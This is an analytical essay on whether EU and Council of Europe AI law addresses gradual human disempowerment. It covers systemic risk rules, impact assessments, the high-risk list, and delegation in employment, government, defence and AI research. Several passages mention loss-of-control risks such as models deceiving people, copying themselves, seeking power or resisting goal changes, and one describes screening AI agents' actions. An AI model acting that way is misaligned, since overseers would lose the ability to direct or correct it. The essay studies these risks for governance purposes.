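Rules about individual decisions don't stop a benefits agency from becoming unable to run its service without AI. Some provisions of European law cover more than individual decisions. The AI Act's rules for the most capable models cover risks to "the society as a whole", and a Council of Europe treaty protects democratic institutions. The AI Act also requires some organisations to assess a system's effects before they use it, and lets the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list.

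### Systemic risk in the AI Act

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Article 3(65), reproduced by Osborne Clarke, defines the systemic risk of such models by three features:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
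- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
- It can spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on the models.

The definition does not require a wrongful decision or an injured person, so it fits structural disempowerment better than Article 14, whose oversight measures are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

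Article 51 places a model under the systemic risk rules if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers. 10,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion of these operations a second, would take about twelve days to reach that total.

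Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. These duties began in August 2025, although providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The duties apply even if nobody complains, and a provider can't avoid them by adding a human reviewer.

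### The four risks that signatories must always assess

Article 55 doesn't list the systemic risks. The most detailed guide to them is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing the code is voluntary. Providers that sign can use it to show how they comply with the Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

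Signatories must assess four risks for every model that the chapter covers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The code defines "loss of control" as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is narrower than the structural disempowerment the term might suggest. This risk may emerge, for example, if a model deceives people, copies itself, seeks power or resists changes to its goals.

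The benefits agency's model might do none of these things. Its provider can retrain it, and the agency can switch it off at any time. The agency would still control the model but may have too few caseworkers left to manage without it.

The ordinary meaning of the definition is that a model escapes human direction, which hasn't happened here. Every cause on the code's list concerns what a model does or how it is built, not an institution that has dismissed its staff. The list isn't exhaustive, though, so a lawyer could still argue that the agency can't "reliably" shut down a model it could never do without.

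Harmful manipulation comes closer to covering AI's influence on culture and politics. The code defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. That could include a model secretly steering voters, but probably not ministers coming to rely on honest, competent AI advice or the public simply preferring films made by AI.

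### The case for including gradual disempowerment

Besides the four fixed risks, signatories must look for others that their model could create. They start from five broad types, the last of which is "risks to society as a whole". The code gives examples that they must draw on, including risks to economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power. Even critics of the gradual disempowerment argument think that most people could lose influence to those who own capital and control AI, which would be a concentration of power.

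To decide whether a risk is systemic, signatories also consider six characteristics that make it more likely to qualify. Gradual disempowerment has four of them:

| Characteristic in the code | Does gradual disempowerment have it? |
|---|---|
| It grows with the model's capabilities | Yes, because a more capable model can take over more work |
| It grows with the model's reach | Yes, because more institutions come to depend on it |
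| It can happen too quickly for safeguards | No, at least in the early stages |
| It can trigger other risks | Yes, if a weaker position in the economy costs people political influence |
| It is difficult or impossible to reverse | Yes, once the people who could do the work have gone |
| A few actors or events can cause it | No, it results from many separate acts of delegation |

The code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet assess fully, and therefore directs signatories to consider where current adoption rates are heading. This could matter a great deal, because gradual disempowerment happens through adoption. A provider that saw its model drafting more of Europe's legislation every quarter would have to consider what would follow if the trend continued.

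Two general rules of interpretation also help. Article 1 of the AI Act includes democracy and the rule of law among the things the Act protects. Under the code, signatories should read its provisions in light of its purpose, so that it remains relevant as AI develops.

### The case against

The first difficulty is that a systemic risk must be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and an older, cheaper model may process claims well enough to replace an agency's caseworkers. But replacing ministers' advisers or company strategists will take much more capable models, so at least these later stages of replacement may qualify.

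The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting favour a narrow scope. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they assumed while drafting that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. Estimates suggest that hundreds of models will exceed the computing threshold within a few years, so the chairs want the Commission to consider raising it and to confirm that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. That would keep regulators focused on the most dangerous models, but it would also make it harder for the duties to cover dependence on ordinary ones.

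Each provider also assesses the risks "stemming from the model" it supplies. If ten companies each supplied a tenth of Europe's ministries, each could truthfully report that withdrawing its model would change very little, because its customers would switch to the other nine. All ten could report this even as the ministries lost the ability to work without AI. Smuha identified the same problem with societal harm in general.

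A provider that took the risk seriously would still have few ways to reduce it. It could refuse to release the model, design it to teach users as well as do their work, or publish figures on which sectors rely on it most. But it can't make a ministry keep employing its drafters, and its shareholders would probably object if it tried to sell less.

A further problem is that the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it isn't clear that lawful, popular and efficient delegation harms anyone. A provider could reasonably argue that its customers chose freely and were pleased with the result.

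On balance, the code permits a signatory to treat gradual disempowerment as a systemic risk, and its reference to adoption rates is a good reason to consider it. A signatory would also have strong arguments for leaving it out. The code does not name the risk, so providers will probably assess it only if the AI Office, which supervises them, asks them to.

Signatories explain how they manage these risks in documents called safety and security frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample *Safety and Security Framework* for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the code's third draft. The sample's summary lists the four fixed risks but no wider loss of human influence. Google is a signatory, and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 was similar. It added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracked but had no category for institutions' growing dependence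 on well-behaved AI.

### Fundamental rights impact assessments

The AI Act's systemic risk rules apply to the company that makes a model, and that company may know little about the benefits agency. Article 27 applies to the agency. As adopted in 2024, it requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It will apply from December 2027, like the other high-risk duties for Annex III systems.

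The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

For its ranking system, the agency might write that it will score every new claim for three years, and that disabled people could face more investigations than other claimants. It would also describe how caseworkers would check the scores and how to appeal. Writing this down is useful because it makes the agency think about a whole group of claimants before anyone is harmed.

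None of the six items requires the agency to state how many claims it could handle if it stopped using the system. If the agency later buys a second system to calculate payments and a third to sort appeals, it assesses each system separately, and all three assessments could describe competent oversight by the same ten people. Article 27 doesn't require the agency to assess the three systems together, or to compare its staff numbers with those from before it adopted the first system.

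A careful agency could use the last item to plan for running the service by hand, since stopping the system is an obvious response if it starts to discriminate. But the plan would have to relate to a risk to people's rights. The agency must also send its results to the market surveillance authority, but it can start using the system without the authority's approval. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to wait for democratic approval.

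Article 27 leaves out critical infrastructure, even though Annex III lists it. Losing human skill at an electricity or water company might be harder for a city to survive than losing it at a benefits office, yet the company has no duty to carry out this assessment.

### Extending the high-risk list

Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses to Annex III without new legislation. A new use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas and endanger health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed.

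AI that drafts benefit rules for a ministry might meet the first condition, because one of the areas is the administration of justice and democratic processes. None of the areas obviously covers newsrooms or software companies, however much of their work they delegate to AI. The Commission has until August 2028 to review the areas themselves, and adding a new one would require legislation.

When the Commission judges the danger of a system, it must consider how widely organisations use it, how autonomously it acts, whether a human can override it, whether affected people can opt out, imbalances of power, and how easily the outcome can be reversed. These criteria also matter for collective control and describe structural disempowerment surprisingly well, but the Commission uses them only to assess harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also weigh the system's benefits to individuals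 and society, so the more useful a system is, the weaker the case for adding it to the high-risk list.

Adding AI-assisted lawmaking to the Act's high-risk list would bring it under the existing duties for high-risk systems. A ministry would need a trained overseer and logs of the system's use. It could meet these duties and still have no staff left who could draft a housing bill without AI.

### The Commission's first review

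The Commission must review the list in Annex III every year. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had missed its first deadline, in August 2025. It published the review in May 2026 as *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, the Commission concluded that Annex III needed no immediate change.

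The Commission had consulted national governments and received 547 responses from companies, civil society groups and others. About 20 per cent of respondents suggested adding or widening uses, or asked whether the list needed new areas. Many governments reasonably thought it was too early to change the list before its rules had started to apply.

The Commission also examined 3,791 AI incidents that an OECD database had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025, mostly from news reports. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30 per cent needed a closer look, and a third of those, roughly 380, concerned the areas in Annex III. The Commission set aside hypothetical incidents that hadn't caused any harm.

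This method works well for harms that somebody notices and reports. A facial recognition system that misidentifies a suspect will probably make the news, but a benefits agency that doesn't replace retiring caseworkers produces no incident, and no one can point to the day it became unable to manage without AI. The report says that a new entry needs "a demonstrable and comparable risk" and that public concern alone isn't enough. By the time anyone could demonstrate that an agency had lost the ability to decide claims unaided, a new entry might come too late to help.

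Several proposals related to dependence. Some respondents wanted the infrastructure category to cover systems that keep a service running as well as safety components. The Commission agreed to monitor how intensively operators use such systems and what harm the systems cause. One government suggested adding AI that grants permits, such as driving and firearms licences. The Commission replied that there was little evidence to justify this, but promised to keep monitoring the issue.

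The review also identified a potential gap in the Act's list of banned practices concerning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Lawmakers had already been pushing for a ban, and they added one through the Digital Omnibus, effective from 2 December 2026. They can evidently act quickly when the harm is obvious and has identifiable victims, but structural disempowerment may never have such victims.

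### A treaty to protect democratic institutions

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

Article 5 of the treaty requires governments to take measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine the "integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions and processes". They must also seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

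The word "effectiveness" in Article 5 is the best legal basis in these texts for addressing structural disempowerment. Elections become less effective if the civil service no longer knows how to carry out a new government's plans, even if nobody's human rights have been violated. Article 5 also doesn't expressly require a hostile user, so a government could apply it to AI that weakens institutions by accident.

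The opposing argument relies on the phrase "used to undermine", which most naturally describes election interference or an attack on the courts. A ministry that adopts AI advisers usually wants to become more effective, and for some years it may succeed. The duty also requires only measures that "seek to ensure" protection, so a government could comply by passing a law on deepfakes while doing nothing about its own dependence on AI.

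Other articles deal more directly with control:

- Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", but doesn't say that a human has to do the overseeing.
- Article 14 requires enough information for affected people to contest a decision and, where appropriate, "the use of the system itself".
- Article 16 requires governments to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
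- Article 19 requires them to seek public discussion of important questions about AI.

Together, these articles come closer to collective control than the AI Act's right to an explanation. People could argue about whether their benefits agency should use a ranking system at all, and a government could ban the system even if it made accurate decisions. However, Article 16 only requires a government to consider a ban, and only for uses that it itself finds incompatible with those values. The information under Article 14 is for people seeking a remedy for human rights violations, which rules out many complaints about dependence.

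The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) has been more direct, affirming that democratic oversight must continue throughout an AI system's life and that AI should empower humans "without replacing them". Its resolutions aren't binding, but they could encourage governments to read the treaty broadly.

### Private companies and missing ratifications

The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, governments must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, but they can choose how. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* connects this difference to the fact that states negotiated the treaty within the Council of Europe.

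Declarations in the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show governments choosing different ways to cover private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them directly, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU says it will apply the principles through the AI Act, though other EU laws may contribute. The treaty may therefore add little to the existing duties of most companies in the EU. The treaty also leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

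By October 2026, the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the website of Alain Berset, the organisation's secretary general. The EU is not a member state, so at least three members and one other signatory, member or not, still have to ratify. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, the treaty couldn't take effect before April 2027 because of a waiting period of at least three months.

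### Do these duties supply what individual rights lack?

The systemic risk rules and the treaty cover much more delegation to AI than the GDPR or the duty of human oversight does. They can apply to a newsroom's language model or a ministry's AI advisers, even if no system makes decisions about particular people. Articles 7 and 27 are narrower, because they depend on the eight areas of Annex III and on harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

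The systemic risk rules also allow larger changes, which would affect every organisation using a model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability or withdraw it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Neither voters nor the benefits agency's claimants can use this power themselves. Withdrawal would also be extremely disruptive if thousands of institutions had no other way to do their work, so the Commission would have to act before they became that dependent.

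None of these provisions limits the total amount of delegation. The AI Office is the institution best placed to notice how much there is, because every signatory must send it a report on each model. The office could compare the reports and ask how many public bodies rely on the same few companies, which no single provider can see. But the chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that the office had too few staff, that they were always working to urgent deadlines, and that nobody was responsible for scanning developments at the frontier. The chairs recommended creating a foresight unit and increasing the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. The foresight unit could monitor institutions' dependence on AI as well as models' capabilities, although the chairs had technical trends in mind.

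The systemic risk rules have withstood political pressure better than the high-risk rules. They started on time, and the Digital Omnibus left them in place while giving the AI Office more powers. One reason may be that they apply to a handful of providers, whereas the high-risk rules affect banks, employers and public bodies across Europe. The survival of the systemic risk rules supports Jedlička's view that societies push back, but it doesn't show whether they would protect people's influence if doing so became expensive. So far, no regulator has told a provider that "society as a whole" includes an institution's ability to work without its model. A provider would have good reason to fight that interpretation, and its customers, who had saved money by reducing their staff, would probably side with it.

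## Uses of AI that no oversight or explanation right reaches

The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, and the rights to an explanation apply only to decisions about a person. Organisations can hand over a great deal of work to AI without triggering either rule. A company can use AI instead of recruiting staff or let software choose its investments, and a minister can ask a chatbot what to do. The Act also excludes defence and much of the research behind new AI.

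Other laws apply to most of these activities, but legislators wrote them to prevent harms such as unfair dismissals, cartels and war crimes. Few of them limit how far an institution can operate without people.

### Jobs that nobody advertises

Annex III's entry on employment covers AI used to filter applications, evaluate candidates, decide on promotion and dismissal, monitor performance, and allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits. These are all ways of managing workers, so the entry doesn't cover an AI system that does their work instead.

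Suppose a call centre employs 1,000 people, a quarter of whom leave each year. It installs an AI system to answer calls and no longer replaces the people who leave. After three years it has about 420 employees. It has dismissed nobody and, having advertised no jobs, has rejected no applicants. The closest provision is probably Article 50(1), reproduced by Osborne Clarke, but it protects callers rather than workers. It requires providers to design such systems so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious.

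Something like this may already be happening in call centres. Global call centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, the only such falls since 2009. In middle-income countries, call centre employment grew in step with other office work until the launch of ChatGPT, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. Half of the call centre workers there who change jobs move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

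Revelio Labs writes that the decline "coincided with" the rise of AI chatbots, which does not mean that chatbots caused it. But employers' plans make a connection plausible. For example, the call centre operator TP aims to save 150 to 170 million euros a year through AI and other cost cuts.

In the Philippines, by contrast, contact centres and business process firms added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. Ayeng (2026) reports in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* that the industry's association considers AI good for the sector. But total employment can grow even if AI replaces some workers, as the economist JC Punongbayan explains in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Firms can cut some positions while adding others, and they might have hired even more people without automation.

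The Philippine and global figures could both be right. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across countries more easily when language is less of a barrier. Companies might therefore use AI to move some calls from Ohio to Manila and to answer others automatically. Revelio Labs found that the decline started in high-income countries, which fits this explanation.

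The wider evidence on jobs is also mixed. Punongbayan cites a June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab, which found no clear relationship between AI use and employment in the United States. A Stanford study from August found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had lagged in occupations exposed to AI, largely because of weaker hiring. The study presents this as descriptive evidence and doesn't claim to have shown a cause. If AI is the cause, it is replacing people in the way that is hardest to challenge, because nobody can identify who would have been hired.

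A workforce can lose skills before AI can do the whole job. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms and individuals will invest less in training for work they expect AI to take over, making the takeover more necessary. Punongbayan warns that if AI removes the simple tasks recruits learn from, employers will demand experienced workers while giving recruits fewer ways to gain experience.

Labour law helps in some cases. EU employers must consult workers' representatives before collective redundancies, but the hypothetical call centre made nobody redundant. Under the 2002 directive on consultation, the representatives could ask to discuss the hiring freeze, but they couldn't veto it.

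Collective agreements can go further, and Article 2(11) of the AI Act expressly allows agreements and national laws that protect workers better than the Act does. In 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, Hollywood's screenwriters won minimum numbers of writers for many television series. The studios also accepted that AI can't count as a writer. Such minimums limit total delegation to AI, which the AI Act does not do. But the screenwriters could win them because the studios still needed writers.

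### Business decisions that concern nobody in particular

Annex III covers AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies. If a bank uses a model to help refuse a woman a loan of 10,000 euros, that use is high-risk. If the bank uses another model to refuse a loan of 10 million euros to a factory with 300 workers, the entry doesn't apply, although all 300 may lose their jobs as a result. The entry on insurance is also limited to natural persons, and covers only life and health insurance. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't help the factory's workers either, because the bank has made no decision about any of them.

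Much of economic life consists of decisions like this, about what to build, which supplier to use and how much to charge. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies already delegate some of them to algorithms, mainly in trading, logistics and product recommendation. They expect AI to make more investment and purchasing decisions as it becomes faster and better at them. Human labour comes with minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, whereas AI has few equivalent costs. In their view, this gives companies a further reason to replace people.

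Rent-setting is a well-documented example. Many American landlords use software from RealPage that recommends a rent for each flat. The software can price a flat before anyone has applied to live there, so its recommendation needn't concern an identifiable tenant. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that the software helped competing landlords align their rents by pooling private data. In November 2025 the company agreed to a settlement that restricts its use of such data.

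Competition law could address this case because the alleged wrong was coordination between rivals. It would help much less if each landlord used a separate system and trusted it completely. Tenants would then face prices that no person had chosen, and nobody would have broken competition law.

Financial law comes closer to requiring human control. EU investment firms that trade by algorithm must test their systems, set limits on orders and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. The cancel function resembles the stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act, but its purpose is to prevent disorderly markets. A firm could meet these requirements even if its staff gradually forgot how to choose investments.

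Company law keeps people formally in charge. German law, for example, requires every member of a public company's management board to be human. The board can still follow its AI's advice every time, and 80,000 Hours' example of the collapsing share price suggests why it might.

One remedy would be to extend the AI Act's oversight duty to important business decisions. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close oversight of AI labour would preserve human influence, because the work will probably become too fast, large and complex for people to follow. Their doubt seems right for thousands of purchasing decisions an hour. It is less convincing for closing a factory, which a company does rarely and can take a month to consider.

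### Drafting laws and awarding contracts

One of Annex III's eight areas, the administration of justice and democratic processes, has only two entries and covers less of government than its name suggests. The first entry covers AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, along with similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. The second covers AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes tools that only help to organise a campaign and whose output voters don't see directly.

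A judge who uses AI to interpret a housing law is therefore using a high-risk system, but the ministry that used AI to write the law probably wasn't. The two entries cover elections and courts, but not most of the government's work in between, including drafting bills, forecasting their effects, planning budgets and advising ministers. Some AI tools used in that work could be high-risk under other entries, for instance if they assess individual benefit claims.

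The two governments that have publicly gone furthest in using AI to govern are outside the EU. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to help write new laws and review and amend existing ones. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement, and said this would make tenders free of corruption. Albania is negotiating to join the EU and would have to adopt the AI Act as a member. But procurement isn't in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, and most bidders are companies, so membership wouldn't by itself make Diella high-risk.

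In a more modest example, the best known in Europe, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and its French competitor Le Chat for a second opinion. Swedish critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. No provision on human oversight or explanation clearly applies to such use. The law didn't require Kristersson to have a trained overseer, and Swedes affected by his policies had no right to ask what role the chatbots had played.

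Calling this a loss of control would be an exaggeration, because Kristersson could ignore the chatbot and prime ministers have always taken advice from people nobody elected. The danger would come later, if ministries no longer employed people who could form an initial opinion without AI.

Constitutional law gives more protection here than any AI law. Parliaments must vote on bills, whoever drafted them, and can dismiss ministers who follow bad advice. Albania's president made Rama responsible for creating and operating Diella, so a person remained accountable for the "minister". EU procurement law also entitles losing bidders to reasons and an independent review. These rules strongly protect explicit influence. But they depend on the people who vote, review or take responsibility still being able to judge the work, and no constitutional rule requires a parliament to keep enough lawyers to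 rewrite a 300-page bill without AI.

### Armies and intelligence services

Article 2(3) excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from the Act. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armed forces. The word "exclusively" limits it, so border police's use of a surveillance system can fall within the Act even if the army uses the same system. Lawmakers had little room to do otherwise because the EU treaties leave national security to member states.

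This exclusion matters a great deal if states have stayed responsive to citizens partly because they needed soldiers and officials. Soldiers sometimes refuse orders. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Autonomous drones programmed to obey whoever held command would probably have carried out the order, and the plotters wouldn't have needed to persuade anyone else. The same reasoning applies less dramatically to intelligence analysts and tax officials.

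AI has already reduced the number of people needed for some military work, which leaves fewer people in a position to object to it. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, for its operational command. The system combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff identify targets and plan operations, though people still approve the targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that a US Army corps using Maven had matched the performance of the targeting operation in the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

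In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on the original Maven project, and Google then decided not to renew its contract. The Pentagon found other suppliers, so the protest changed Google's conduct but didn't stop the programme.

Military law covers some of the AI uses that Article 2(3) excludes. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish between combatants and civilians, and most countries are bound by treaty to review new weapons for legality. These rules protect the people a weapon might hit, but do not address whether a government still needs its own population.

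National constitutions can be more useful. Germany's government generally needs the consent of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, before it sends armed forces on operations abroad. But the statute on this consent defines such an operation by the involvement of soldiers, so it might be unclear whether an operation carried out almost entirely by machines needs consent.

### AI that helps to build AI

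Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report from September 2026. The figure is for August, up from about 1 per cent in March. AI collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the research work. Claude didn't operate fully autonomously in any part that Anthropic measured.

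Article 2(8) is the exclusion that best fits this work. It covers "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. When Claude helps build its successor, its work is part of developing an unreleased model. A European company doing the same work could rely on the same exclusion, except for testing in real-world conditions.

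Article 2(6) of the Act also excludes AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that companies use for research or prototyping before releasing them. Neither exclusion fits a version of Claude that is already on sale. But Annex III doesn't list AI research, so using Claude for it doesn't make Claude high-risk.

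It is less clear whether the Act would apply to a more capable model that a company kept for its own researchers. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use" in the EU, so the exclusion for development might end once the researchers began relying on the model. The company could reply that Article 2(6) applied because research was the model's sole purpose. If it later sold the model in the EU, the systemic risk duties would cover risks from the model's development as well as its use.

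In any case, the scale of AI agents' work makes it difficult for people to oversee each action. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screens each action before an agent carries it out. It blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. Reviewing each decision for one second would have required about 2,000 full-time reviewers, so software must do most of the screening.

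AI seems to be making the research faster as well as cheaper. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed staff. According to Globaia's summary of the results, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speedup, mainly by helping human researchers. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

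Automating AI research would weaken collective control in two ways. AI companies have depended on a small number of skilled researchers, who can protest or resign, as Google employees did over Project Maven. These researchers will have less influence if models can do the research. Faster research also gives legislators less time to respond to other developments in AI, and laws such as the AI Act take years to negotiate.

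The public can't easily follow these changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that public benchmarks measure what models can do but not how much they speed up AI development, so evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. The company also plans to have outside evaluators check these figures. Answering the third of the four questions requires a measure of how much work people still lead, and no benefits agency or ministry has to publish one. Anthropic chose to publish such a measure but could stop.

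Some other laws do cover how AI companies use AI internally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, which could include a model escaping its developer's control. A company whose models do nearly all of its research as instructed would have no such risk to report, even though very few people might understand how it builds them.

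### News, entertainment and persuasion

The AI Act's rules on culture and public debate deal mainly with deception. Article 5 bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the techniques seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. It also bans AI that harmfully exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both rules would probably cover a chatbot that tricks lonely pensioners out of their savings, but neither would cover one whose company people genuinely prefer to their neighbours'.

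Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Organisations that publish deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images or recordings, must disclose that the content is artificial, though the disclosure can be discreet in satire, fiction and art. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

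That last exception could cover a newspaper written almost entirely by AI. The Act doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, and an editor who spent two minutes on each article could review 200 in a working day. The newspaper wouldn't have to label its articles as AI-generated, and it would need only a handful of journalists.

The machine-readable marks could still serve a collective purpose, because researchers could use them to estimate how much of what people read, watch and hear comes from AI, and whether the share is rising. The estimates would be rough, since simple editing tools are exempt and some marks will be easy to remove, and Article 50 doesn't require anyone to act on them.

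Two older bodies of law give companies some reason to keep people involved in culture. American courts have held that a work created by AI alone can't receive copyright, so a film studio that wants to stop others from copying its films needs human authors. How much they must contribute is less settled. The EU also requires streaming services to fill at least 30 per cent of their catalogues with European works. Lawmakers wanted to protect European producers from foreign competition, but their definition refers to works made mainly with authors and workers who live in Europe, so a film generated without human authors or workers might not count.

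## Whether individual safeguards add up to collective control

Most delegation to AI falls outside the rules on human oversight and explanation. Where they do apply, these rules might still protect collective control if many individual safeguards together kept institutions dependent on people and answerable to them. The table applies the four questions to the main laws.

| Law | Which uses does it reach? | What can people change? | Does it limit total delegation? | How has it fared under pressure? |
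|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about a person that software makes alone or nearly alone | One outcome; regulators can end an unlawful practice | No | EU governments are considering a looser contract exception |
| AI Act, human oversight | High-risk systems | One output; the deployer must suspend a risky system | No | Delayed until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, right to an explanation | Decisions based on most Annex III systems | Nothing directly | No | Wording intact, but probably delayed in practice |
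| Platform Work Directive | Work organised through an app | Representatives can object in advance and help to end unlawful practices | No, but platforms must report how many people work through them | 23 governments missed the deadline |
| French and German public law | Government decisions that software makes alone | Parliament can withdraw its permission | Partly | Mostly intact, though parliaments can authorise more automation |
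| Canada's directive | Federal decisions that software makes or supports | One outcome; ministers must approve the riskiest systems | No | Wider than at first, but ministers can rewrite it |
| UK, California and Colorado | Significant decisions about a person | Usually one outcome | No | Loosened in all three |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact AI, including energy and transport | Little directly | No | Fines suspended |
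| AI Act, systemic risk | The most capable general-purpose models | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No | Started on time |
| Council of Europe treaty | Mainly public authorities | Governments can consider bans | No | Not yet in force |

None of these laws caps how much work an institution may hand over to AI. Germany and France come closest. Germany keeps software from exercising discretion alone, and France requires an authority to master its algorithm.

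The laws differ most in who can use them. Officials generally hold the powers with the widest effects, while the people affected hold narrower ones. German voters are a partial exception, because they can elect a parliament that withdraws its permission for automation.

Legislators have loosened or delayed most of the rules that would cost thousands of businesses money. Rules that cover a few AI providers or the state's own decisions have lasted better. But this is a small sample, and some of the surviving rules have not yet cost anyone much money.

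### A change of policy that nobody approved

A fictional agency decides 100,000 claims for hardship payments a year. An AI system recommends a decision on each claim, and a trained reviewer with full authority checks it. Reviewers override 2 per cent of the recommendations, or 2,000 a year. After their corrections, the agency approves 70 per cent of claims.

In January the supplier installs a new version of the model, trained on more recent claims. It is less likely to approve people with irregular earnings, and the agency's approval rate falls to 65 per cent. On the same 100,000 claims, that means 65,000 approvals instead of 70,000, so at least 5,000 outcomes change. If the update turned 7,000 approvals into refusals and 2,000 refusals into approvals, the rate would fall by the same five points, but 9,000 people would get a different answer.

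The update changes at least two and a half times as many outcomes in a year as the reviewers do, and the reviewers might not notice it. A reviewer who checks 40 files a day would see about 14 refusals instead of 12, when the number typically varies by about three from day to day. Anyone counting decisions across the whole agency would notice within a week. Out of 2,000 claims, about 700 would be refused instead of 600, and chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than 40.

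Every decision can still comply with the rules on oversight and explanation. The reviewers are competent and free to disagree, as the AI Act requires. Each refused claimant gets an accurate explanation, perhaps that her earnings varied too much from month to month. If the reviews are meaningful, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. A court following *SCHUFA* might decide that reviewers who accept 98 per cent of recommendations contribute too little to the decisions, but a statute with suitable safeguards could then authorise automated decisions.

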